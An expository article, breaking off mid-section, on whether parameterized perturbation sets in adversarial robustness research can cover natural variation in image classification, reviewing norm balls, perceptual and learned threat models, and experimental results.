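# Can a parameterized threat model cover natural variation?

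## Threat models, perturbation sets and natural variation

In machine learning, a threat model specifies the input changes that a system has to withstand. The term comes from computer security, where it describes what an attacker can do. It became central to machine learning after researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such an altered picture is called an adversarial example. The standard defense, adversarial training, is to define a set of permitted alterations and train the classifier on the worst ones that a search finds in that set.

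Images also change without any attacker. The sun goes behind a cloud, snow settles on a traffic sign, or someone buys a different camera, but the correct answer stays the same. Researchers have gradually widened the sets of changes they specify, from tiny pixel changes to fog, warping and snow, partly in the hope that training against a broad enough set will also protect a system against this natural variation. They disagree about whether it can. When developers call a system robust, they mean robust to a stated set of changes, but the people who rely on it may encounter changes outside that set. Most of the evidence comes from image classification.

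### Worst-case risk and adversarial training

A computer stores a photograph x as a list of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A classifier f_θ turns that list into a label, using weights θ, which are numbers adjusted during training. A loss function L measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label y, with higher values for worse answers. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimize the risk, which is the average loss over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution D.

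Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside that average. For every x they specify which changes the opponent may make. If S(x), the perturbation set, stands for all the changed versions of x that the threat model allows, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

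The inner maximum is the highest loss over all changed pictures x′ in S(x). The expectation E averages these highest losses over the data to give the worst-case risk. The outer minimum is the search for weights that make this risk small.

Adversarial training alternates between the two levels. For each training picture, projected gradient descent changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the picture back into S(x) if it has left the set, and repeats. A training step then adjusts the weights to improve the classifier on the resulting picture. The inner search is approximate and can miss the worst member of S(x), so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image models, treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

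Mądry and colleagues point out that if the worst-case loss is low, no permitted change will fool the classifier. A low loss implies nothing about pictures outside S(x). The formula also uses the same y for x and every x′, which is right only if every member of S(x) has the same correct answer as x, a property called label preservation. Where this property fails, training pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer. Croce and colleagues therefore adopt size limits that earlier researchers chose so that the true label should not change.

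A full threat model includes more than S(x). Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat it as the rules of a game, which specify the attacker's goals, knowledge of the system and available moves. S(x) describes only the moves of an attacker who starts from a given x, and many real attackers don't start from one. A spammer, for example, can compose an image from scratch, so the image has no original to stay close to. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match does start from an original, but can crop it or film it off a television screen, as long as the audience can still enjoy the fight.

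### How the sets grew

The most common perturbation set is a norm ball, which holds all pictures within a fixed distance ε of x:

$$S(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The Lp norm measures the distance between two images pixel value by pixel value. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value. An L-infinity ball of radius ε therefore lets every value change by up to ε, independently of its neighbors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity radius is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures, it is 4/255. Croce and colleagues use these radii for their leaderboard, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust models at the same radii.

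Brightening a photograph shows why a threat model might need to cover more than the customary L-infinity and L2 balls. Adding 20% of the pixel range to every value raises each one by 0.2 × 255 = 51 steps, so if no pixel saturates (hits the ceiling at 255), the brightened picture lies at an L-infinity distance of 51/255 from the original. That is over six times the customary radius of 8/255, which allows a uniform brightening of only about 3% of the range, and nearly thirteen times the 4/255 used for ImageNet. The gap is wider still in L2 distance. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the shift is 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11, against a customary radius of 0.5. Yet a frog in the brightened picture is still recognizable as a frog. Such changes are also common in practice. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and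 Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists brightness among the common corruptions of photographs, since it varies with daylight.

Gilmer and colleagues note that moving a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change in any Lp norm. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, show a rose hip under noise, motion blur and altered saturation. Each version is at an L-infinity distance of 240/255 from the original, close to the largest possible, yet still shows a rose hip. An L-infinity ball large enough to include such pictures also includes pictures at the same distance that show something else.

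Researchers turned instead to parametric families. A fixed function A takes the picture x and a parameter δ and returns a changed picture. Letting δ range over a bounded set Δ gives

$$S(x)=\{A(x,\delta) : \delta\in\Delta\}$$

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) uses this general form, with the norm ball as the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ, where the size of δ is limited. In this form, δ is a single number for uniform brightening and an angle for rotation. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced much richer families. Its fog comes from the parameters of an algorithm that ordinarily renders random fog effects, and its elastic warp shifts every pixel slightly in a smooth pattern. On a 224 × 224 image, the warp has two parameters per pixel, or about 100,000 in total, so a parametric threat model need not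 be low-dimensional.

These families are not generally subsets of one another. Brightening by up to 20% overlaps with the 8/255 ball only at the faintest brightenings, and a speckle of noise well inside the ball belongs to no brightness family. Widening a threat model this way usually means adding another set to a list, which leaves the gaps between the sets uncovered.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead change the distance measure. They allow every picture that a person could not tell apart from x, and they estimate perceptual distance with a neural network, since nobody has a formula for human eyesight. Robey and colleagues learn A from example pictures to cover changes that nobody can write as a function, such as a change of weather in a street scene. Wong and Kolter (2020) do the same in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*.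 *From Snow to Rain* (2026) continues this approach by training classifiers on a learned model of variation with an adjustable limit on severity.

### Natural against constructed, worst case against average

Natural variation consists of all the ways real inputs differ while the correct answer stays the same, whether or not anyone has described them. A fog filter laid over a sunny photograph imitates natural variation, but a programmer constructed it. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, a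 set of photographs of objects in a variety of scenes.

Constructed shifts are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can apply the same change to any picture. In a natural shift, the lighting, the composition and the kinds of objects may all differ at once. Taori and colleagues stress that such variations lack a precise definition because nobody created them.

A separate choice concerns scoring. Worst-case scoring counts a picture as correct only if the classifier is right on every member of S(x). Average-case scoring draws changes at random and counts how often the classifier is right. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as an average,

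$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

where c is one corruption, such as blur or snow, from a collection C, and P is the probability of a correct answer. Ideally each corruption gets a weight that approximates its real-world frequency. Weather does not hunt for a classifier's weak spot, so the average seems the more natural fit for it. The worst case suits an attacker, or a designer who cares about rare failures more than typical ones.

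Average-case and worst-case scoring can each be used with synthetic or natural data. Kang and colleagues generate fog both at random and by searching for the fog parameters that do the most damage. Taori and colleagues include a worst-case test on unedited video frames. They take a group of neighboring frames that look alike to a person and score the classifier on the frame where it does worst. A figure for "robustness to fog" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the fog was real and whether the test searched for the worst case.

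### Three questions inside one

The question "Does the family span natural variation?" can mean at least three things. We write N(x) for the set of natural variants of x.

Coverage is the strict sense of "span": S(x) contains N(x). What makes it attractive is a small piece of mathematics. A maximum over a set can never exceed the maximum over a larger set that contains it, so under coverage

$$\max_{x'\in N(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)$$

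If S(x) covers every natural variant of x, a classifier with a low worst-case loss on S(x) has a low loss on all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Coverage alone is easy to achieve. The set of all possible pictures covers everything, but a classifier that was robust on it would have to give every picture the same label. Coverage is useful only if S(x) also preserves the label, and most of the difficulty is in getting both. Wong and Kolter use a form of coverage that can be checked: given a picture and an observed changed version of it, S(x) must contain something within a small distance of the changed version.

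A weaker hope is that robustness transfers. Training on S(x) might suffice for natural variants that S(x) does not contain, perhaps because a classifier that withstands warping comes to rely on features that also remain usable in snow. No inequality guarantees this, so only experiments can show whether it happens for a given family and a given kind of natural change. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), the group that later built the fog and warp families, ask when and how much robustness to one type of constructed change carries over to others. Taori and colleagues ask whether robustness to constructed changes carries over to real data.

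Coverage is also difficult to check because nobody has a description of N(x). Wong and Kolter observe that real-world changes are often "virtually impossible to write down as a formal set of equations". If someone could describe N(x), they could use it as the perturbation set, which would settle the question. Researchers have only samples of natural variation, which can refute coverage if one falls outside S(x) but cannot prove it, however many fall inside. Even refuting coverage is difficult, because a street photographed in a snowstorm usually comes without a matching photograph of the same scene in sunshine, and without that x there is no S(x) to check. Wong and Kolter's method depends on collecting such pairs.

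Someone can deny that a threat model covers natural variation and still expect robustness to transfer to it, so part of the disagreement in the literature is between people who are answering different questions. On coverage, Kang and colleagues hold that any "single, simple-to-define" type of perturbation is probably too narrow for what a deployed model will encounter. Gilmer and colleagues say that the norm ball in particular does not capture real security threats. Laidlaw and colleagues are more hopeful about coverage and propose one set broad enough to hold every imperceptible change, but they do not aim to cover perceptible changes such as a snowstorm. Robey and colleagues, like Wong and Kolter, try to cover one observed kind of variation at a time by learning it from data. Taori and colleagues address transfer. They would judge a training method on unmodified images by its effective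 robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what the model's ordinary test accuracy predicts. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider whether anyone could tell that a threat model's coverage was complete. They argue that defenders cannot anticipate every future type of attack, and so should build models that they can update quickly when a new one appears.

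## The case that a wider family only moves the boundary

Researchers who doubt that a written list of changes can cover deployment tend to point to what earlier lists left out. Kang and colleagues cite fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, which other researchers have used to fool image classifiers and which are "difficult to even mathematically specify". They also cite small rotations and shifts, which are easy to specify but still fool models hardened against L-infinity changes. They doubt that relying on any single type of change is enough and recommend testing against several, which leaves open that a long list might do better. But they concede that even several types together may leave out changes that occur in practice.

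Kang and colleagues have kept adding to their own list of attacks. Their study of transfer used five types. The first version of the benchmark with the fog and the warp used six, and a later version has nineteen, including a wood-grain pattern, colored polygons and a glitch effect that shifts the color channels within horizontal bars. In that later version, they define the robustness they care about as average accuracy over a population of possible attackers, but they have to substitute eight attacks from the list to measure it. They expect the same gap in practice, because a developer will seldom know in advance every attack or corruption a deployed system will face.

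Gilmer and colleagues make a similar complaint about road signs. Researchers had studied attackers who subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But the car also has to cope with signs that have blown over in the wind, intersections where the sign is missing, and pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts, none of which is a small edit to a photograph of a stop sign. A developer also can't just specify all changes that preserve the content, because "there is no obvious function" for determining which changes do. Some of the best measures of whether two images have similar content are themselves neural networks, so using one would mean relying on the kind of model whose robustness is in doubt.

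Natural variation, which nobody designed, comes with no list of parameters. Taori and colleagues tested models on seven natural shifts and warn that even if someone completely solved all seven, "other shifts would remain a concern".

### The argument and its premises

The function A and the range Δ of its parameters are fixed before deployment, but the pictures seen in deployment vary along factors that are not among those parameters. Training constrains the classifier only on the pictures that A and Δ generate, so it guarantees nothing about the pictures that the other factors produce.

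Simulated snow is one example. An earlier snow filter drew every flake at the same angle. Kang and colleagues widened it so that flakes fall at different angles, and their attack searches for the most damaging intensity and direction. But real snow also settles on the roofs of cars, hides lane markings and makes drivers turn on their headlights. The attack has no parameter for any of these effects.

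The last step of the argument can be made exact. The worst-case risk depends on a classifier f only through its outputs on pictures that belong to some S(x). Take an f with a low worst-case risk, and a picture z that lies in none of these sets. Now define a classifier g that agrees with f everywhere except at z, where it gives the wrong label. Its worst-case risk is exactly the same as f's, so a low worst-case risk cannot rule out an error at z. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* puts the situation in terms of sets. That 2022 paper defines an unforeseen adversary as one whose set T(x) strictly contains the set S(x) that the defender assumed, so that

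$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)$$

The same inequality made coverage attractive, but the training set S(x) is now on the smaller side, so a low loss on the left does not bound the loss on the right.

Suppose the developer adds a family for snow on roofs. The same reasoning then applies to any picture outside the enlarged set, so widening the set only moves the boundary. The argument would fail if the enlarged set contained every natural variant, so the premise that some factors remain unlisted needs new evidence each time the set grows. An attacker can supply that evidence deliberately. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Weather doesn't adapt to training sets, so the evidence for natural variation is that people who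 have looked for changes outside the current list have kept finding them. Dai and colleagues start from a similar premise about future attacks when they advise developers to plan for quick updates.

The premise also needs careful wording, because S(x) is a set of pictures, not causes. A brightness family has no parameter for thin cloud, but it may still contain the resulting picture if the cloud only darkens the image evenly. The argument needs a factor that produces pictures outside S(x), and an unlisted factor may or may not do that.

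### From no guarantee to failure

The classifier g is artificial. Nobody trains a network that is right everywhere except on one chosen picture, and what a real network does at z depends on what it has learned from other pictures. The same construction would cast doubt on ordinary learning, since one can take a classifier with perfect training accuracy and change all its answers on new photographs. But if the new photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs, accuracy on a large held-out sample is a good estimate of accuracy on the rest. This argument does not apply to a factor that was absent from the data.

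The argument shows that robustness on S(x) does not guarantee robustness on the pictures that unlisted factors produce. Predicting that the classifier will fail on those pictures also requires the empirical premise that robustness does not transfer to them.

Gilmer and colleagues give a small demonstration of such a failure. Mądry and colleagues had trained a model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps away from a bright one. A person could still read the digits, but the model was 0% robust to the attack. In a cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the model, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of tries before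 the model made an error was six. A larger norm ball would not have helped, because a ball big enough to contain the altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits.

This result comes from one defense on a very simple dataset, and Gilmer and colleagues call it unsurprising because the defense was designed only for the norm ball. It is weak evidence about richer families. Gilmer and colleagues add that Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce the norm ball as a toy problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. The best solutions turned out to optimize the toy measure directly, and they "seem not to generalize to other threat models". Results from larger experiments are mixed. Kang and colleagues found that training against one type of change can lower robustness to others, and Taori and colleagues found little transfer to real data. But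 results on the later version of the benchmark showed that general progress in computer vision had brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing the missing premise by collecting families of changes that preserve content, holding one or more of them out of training, and measuring how well the classifier handles those. The benchmark by Kang and colleagues takes this approach and forbids defenders from training on the test attacks. But someone still had to describe each held-out family. A good score is therefore evidence of transfer between describable changes, and transfer to changes that nobody has described could be harder.

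A narrow threat model can be useful even without any guarantee outside it. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that its designers made robust to deliberately misspelled words. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it addressed a tactic spammers were using at the time.

### Counting dimensions

A quicker argument against coverage is based on counting dimensions. A color picture of 224 × 224 pixels is a point in a space of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 dimensions. A smooth family with k parameters traces out a surface of at most k dimensions in that space. If k is smaller than 150,528, the surface has measure zero, meaning that it has no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. Even the elastic warp, with about 100,000 parameters, has measure zero. By this argument, a set with no volume is very unlikely to contain the images that will appear in deployment.

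But natural variation may also take up none of the space. If a camera moves around a parked car and nothing else in the scene changes, six numbers describe all the resulting photographs, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation. Whether one thin surface contains another depends on where they lie as well as how many dimensions they have.

The number of dimensions can be a misleading guide to what a threat model covers. The family of uniform brightness changes has one parameter and no volume, but it contains a picture brightened by 20% of the pixel range. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 leaves that picture out, even though the ball has the full number of dimensions and a positive volume.

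A stronger, more careful version of the argument is that two low-dimensional surfaces passing through the same point of a very large space will usually meet nowhere else nearby, unless something aligns them. Two curves that cross in the middle of a room are an example. A family chosen blindly would therefore almost certainly miss natural variation, but programmers design a fog filter to look like fog. The argument does explain why rendered fog will hardly ever match a real foggy photograph in all 150,528 values, and why Wong and Kolter ask only that S(x) contain something close to the observed picture. Once a small distance in every direction is allowed, the enlarged family has volume, and the objection from measure zero no longer applies.

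Volume is also a poor guide to how much a set of errors matters. Gilmer and colleagues suggest in their main text that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack, but Goodfellow, a coauthor, argues in his own subsection that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Its pictures form a set of measure zero, but for most undefended models that set contains an error with very high probability. By the same reasoning, a natural factor that produces only a thin set of pictures can still cause frequent errors.

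### A classifier with three features

If neither logic nor geometry settles what happens outside the set, it helps to look at a case small enough to solve completely. Suppose a classifier separates stop signs (y = +1) from other road signs (y = −1) using three features: color a, outline b and lettering c. On a clean picture each feature equals y. The classifier computes

$$s = w_a a + w_b b + w_c c$$

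with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and it predicts the sign of s. Mud, colored light or graffiti can flip a feature, so that it points to the wrong class.

The margin is the product of y and s, and it is positive when the classifier is right. On a clean picture, the margin is 1. Flipping a feature with weight w changes its contribution from +w to −w, which lowers the margin by 2w. If the flipped features have total weight W, the margin is 1 − 2W, so the classifier is right exactly when W is below 1/2.

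Widening a threat model can remove protection against changes it doesn't include. If the threat model allows either a or b to flip, but not both at once, equal weights of 1/3 are robust to it. They also withstand a flip of c alone, which the threat model doesn't include. If the threat model is widened so that a and b may flip together, robustness requires w_a + w_b to be below 1/2, so w_c must be above 1/2. If an unlisted factor then flips c alone, the margin is 1 − 2w_c, which is negative, so the classifier is always wrong.

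| Flipped features | Margin with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Margin with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.33 | −0.2 |
| a and b | −0.33 | 0.2 |
| a and c | −0.33 | −0.6 |
| b and c | −0.33 | −0.6 |

A classifier with equal weights labels a sign correctly when any one feature is flipped, but incorrectly when any two are. A stop sign with its color and outline flipped has the features (−1, −1, +1), and so does another kind of sign with only its lettering flipped. Any classifier that uses only these features, linear or not, must give both signs the same label, so it will get one of them wrong. Telling them apart requires more information, such as a fourth feature for where the sign stands.

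In the same example, widening can also help against a factor the developer didn't list. Suppose frost, which is not on the list, flips both the color and the outline. Because frost acts only through a and b, the wider set already contains its effects. The classifier with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 still classifies correctly under frost, while the one with equal weights fails. Whether widening hurts or helps depends on which features the unlisted factor acts through, and the list doesn't show which those are.

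### Shortcuts in trained networks

Every feature in that example can flip. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes a similar linear model in which one core feature carries the real content and stays intact. The other features, such as the water behind a waterbird, are shortcuts that predict the label in training but may not in deployment. Swapping backgrounds at random makes the background useless for predicting the label, and in the model a classifier trained only on pictures edited this way gives it no weight. Each feature has a strength, and the classifier is right when the core feature and the remaining shortcuts that point to the correct label together outweigh those that point to the wrong one.

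In one example, the core has strength 2, the watermark 1.5 and the background 3. When only the background misleads, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the classifier is right only because of the watermark. If training removes the watermark as a clue, the total drops to 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier is wrong. If training removes the background instead, the classifier is right in every case, because the core outweighs the watermark even when the watermark misleads. Alavi proves that in this model removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of misleading shortcuts, although it can lower accuracy on particular combinations. This guarantee does not extend to the three-feature classifier, because the feature it relies on after training can itself flip.

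Alavi found the same pattern in trained networks. One experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, with a watermark added as a second shortcut. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds where only the background was misleading. But accuracy on the worst group rose by much more, from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomized, to 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and to 98.2% with both. Breadth also helped in a language task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Training on all twelve families of rewrites raised accuracy on a challenge set from 59.0% to 64.7%, and no narrower selection did better.

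Partial lists did much worse in another experiment. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to small pictures of cats and dogs and randomized four of them in training. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where the only misleading shortcuts came from the other four. Of the 15 groups of such pictures, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. Alavi concludes that this rules out transfer to the unlisted families, but the setup made transfer unlikely. In the version with four shortcuts, each one agreed with the label 95% of the time, while the animal alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%. A network that could no longer use some of the shortcuts could therefore gain a lot of accuracy by using the rest. The edits were also random, so the experiment doesn't show what a worst-case search during training would have done.

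The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes the same danger more generally: removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit others that nobody has identified. A test for the known shortcuts won't reveal this.

Alavi's analysis offers some hope because the list need not be complete, as long as the core outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. But a developer cannot calculate their combined weight, because it includes shortcuts that nobody has found. Alavi also derives a statistical bound on a trained model's error, but it applies only to the listed edits. No method that relies on observed data alone could extend the bound to unlisted edits, because two causal models can fit the same data perfectly and still predict different results when the shortcuts flip.

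## The case that a rich enough family can cover what matters

Researchers who are more hopeful about coverage generally accept that nobody can list every factor that changes a photograph, so they try to define S(x) without a list. One approach is to include every change too small for a person to notice. Another is to learn the set from examples of real changes. A third is to train in a simulator that varies so much that a real scene looks like one more simulated scene. A set built in any of these ways can include the effects of factors its designer never considered.

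### Every change a person would miss

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a set of imperceptible changes to an image. The set isn't defined by type of change, so it has no gaps between brightness, warping and noise. It includes a change that combines a little of all three, as long as the combined effect is invisible.

To estimate how different two pictures look to a person, they use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure that other researchers introduced in 2018. A convolutional image classifier processes a picture in layers, each of which turns its input into a grid of numbers called activations. LPIPS compares two pictures by their activations instead of their pixels. In each layer it rescales the activations at every grid position to length 1, then divides them by the square root of the number of positions, so that a layer with a fine grid does not outweigh the rest. Joining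 the layers gives one long vector φ(x). The distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their vectors, and the neural perceptual threat model is a ball in that distance:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2,\qquad S(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}$$

Gilmer and colleagues had warned against using one neural network to measure similarity when testing another. Laidlaw and colleagues compared one such measure, LPIPS, with human judgments. Online participants saw two pictures for a second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the pictures were the same. One was an original from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the other was usually an adversarial version of it from one of seven attacks. Over about 14,000 judgments, the LPIPS distance computed with an older network called AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different"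 answers. Two of the seven attacks search for errors inside the LPIPS ball, so the study included pictures made to exploit the measure. But the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so the LPIPS distance could still differ from human judgment on individual pictures, and one such picture is enough for an attacker.

Perceptual adversarial training puts this ball into the worst-case objective of Mądry and colleagues. The inner search is harder than for a norm ball, because no simple formula moves a picture back into the set. The training attack instead looks for the x′ that maximizes

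$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

The second term is zero inside the ball and grows with distance beyond its boundary. One version uses AlexNet to compute the distance. The other uses the classifier's own activations, so the ball changes during training.

The table gives the percentage of ImageNet-100 test pictures that each classifier labeled correctly. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, the recoloring attack changes colors across the whole picture, and the JPEG attack alters the picture's frequency components. "All five" is union accuracy, the share of pictures labeled correctly under all five attacks. The last column shows accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack.

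| Training | Unaltered | Spatial | Recoloring | JPEG | L2 | L-infinity | All five | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Spatial | 77.1 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

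Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet it reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, against 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. Spatial training, which covers a narrow family, reached 65.3% accuracy on its own attack and under 4% on each of the others. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference by measuring how far each attack moves an image. The five attacks differ enormously in Lp distance, so a norm ball would have to be huge to include them all, but a moderate radius is enough in LPIPS distance because the attacks are comparable by that measure.

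A fairer comparison is with a classifier trained on all the listed attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the list had four attacks, training against the worst of the four gave a union accuracy of 21.4%. Perceptual training with the AlexNet distance, which uses one broad set of allowed changes instead of those attacks, reached 27.8% in about a quarter of the time. However, it scored 71.6% on unaltered pictures, compared with 84.0% for the classifier trained on the four attacks. The version of perceptual training that uses the classifier's own activations scored 82.4% on unaltered pictures, but its union accuracy was 21.9%, about the same as that classifier's.

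The 2.4% in the last column makes it hard to read these results as a success for coverage. The coverage inequality helps only if the worst-case loss on S(x) is low, and here it is very high. Even if the LPIPS ball contained all five attacks, the inequality would guarantee only that union accuracy is at least 2.4%. The other thirty points were measured for this classifier on five particular attacks, and the result could be different with a sixth.

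Laidlaw and colleagues also report that nearly all the pictures vulnerable to an L2 or spatial attack are vulnerable to their perceptual attack, and they take this as validation of the threat model. This overlap is weaker evidence than the distance measurements, because an attack that succeeds on almost every picture will also succeed on nearly all the pictures vulnerable to a weaker attack, whether or not one perturbation set contains the other.

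The perceptual threat model has a more basic limit for natural variation, because it excludes changes that are easy to notice, such as fog, a new viewpoint or a snowstorm. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish it from an "unrestricted" threat model, which includes any picture that people label correctly and the classifier does not. They note that a visible sticker may fall only under the unrestricted model. Perceptual training did improve robustness to the common corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, compared with ordinary adversarial training. Many of those corruptions are plainly visible, so the improvement reflects transfer to changes outside the perceptual threat model.

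### Sets learned from pairs

Wong and Kolter's method learns which changes to allow from pairs of pictures (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same scene under different lighting. The allowed changes can therefore include ones that anyone would notice.

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder receives both pictures and summarizes the difference between them in a short code z. A decoder g receives x and z and tries to reproduce x̃. A further network, the prior, receives only x and estimates which codes are likely. The training objective rewards accurate reproduction and penalizes codes that the prior would not expect. Afterwards the encoder has done its work, and the perturbation set consists of everything the decoder produces from a bounded range of codes, measured relative to the prior's estimate:

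$$S(x)=\{g(z,x) : \|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

This is a parametric family with g in place of A and z in place of δ, except that g was not written by hand.

Since nobody wrote it, somebody has to check it. With η as the permitted error, Wong and Kolter's checkable form of coverage, which they call the necessary subset property, becomes

$$\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon} d\big(g(z,x),\tilde{x}\big)\le\eta$$

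The sufficient likelihood property requires that a code drawn at random give x̃ a high enough probability on average. A set that contains the observed change only at rarely drawn codes would have the necessary subset property but would be a poor source of random training examples. Wong and Kolter prove that their generator has both properties once its training objective reaches a stated level, though they note that real networks may not attain the theoretical limits. They also measure both properties on test data.

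Their larger experiment on CIFAR-10 used twelve blur, weather and digital corruptions at the highest severity. On test images, the best code reproduced the corrupted version with an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random code. They then trained classifiers in several ways. The worst-case columns below give accuracy when an attack searches the learned set for the most damaging code, at three radii.

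| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Worst case, ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| L-infinity adversarial | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| On the corrupted pictures | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
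| Adversarial on the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Adversarial training on the learned set beat training directly on the corrupted pictures it was learned from in every column of the results, including the three corruptions that neither method had used. Those three came from the same blur, weather and digital categories as the training corruptions, so they are similar to them rather than a new kind of change.

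The worst-case figures need more careful reading, partly because the attack searches the same learned set that the last classifier trained on, which gives that classifier an obvious advantage. The radii also mark the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes that the encoder assigns to real corrupted pictures, so a quarter of the pictures have codes outside even the largest radius, although a code inside it may produce a similar picture.

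The lighting experiment is closer to natural variation, because a camera recorded the changes. The data consist of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the task is to label the material at each point of the picture. At the largest radius, adversarial training on the learned set reached 35.4% worst-case accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the varied photographs. On the recorded lighting changes, direct training was more accurate (45.2% compared with 41.7%), so it would have been the better choice for a developer who cares about typical lighting.

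### Learning weather from two piles of photographs

Pairs of pictures showing the same scene in different weather are hard to get, so Robey and colleagues use two unpaired, unlabeled sets, one taken in clear conditions and the other in, for example, snow. An image translation network called MUNIT splits each picture into a code for its content and a code for its conditions. Keeping the content and varying the conditions gives a function G(x, δ), which they call a model of natural variation. Training adjusts G until its outputs, for random clear pictures and random δ, have the same distribution as the snowy pictures.

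The parameter δ has only two dimensions for small images of digits and eight for ImageNet images. If such a low-dimensional surface covers any real snow, it is because the surface was fitted to data.

Robey and colleagues then train a classifier on the outputs of G. One algorithm draws several values of δ and keeps those with the highest loss, another follows the gradient to find a δ with high loss, and a third adds random draws to the training data.

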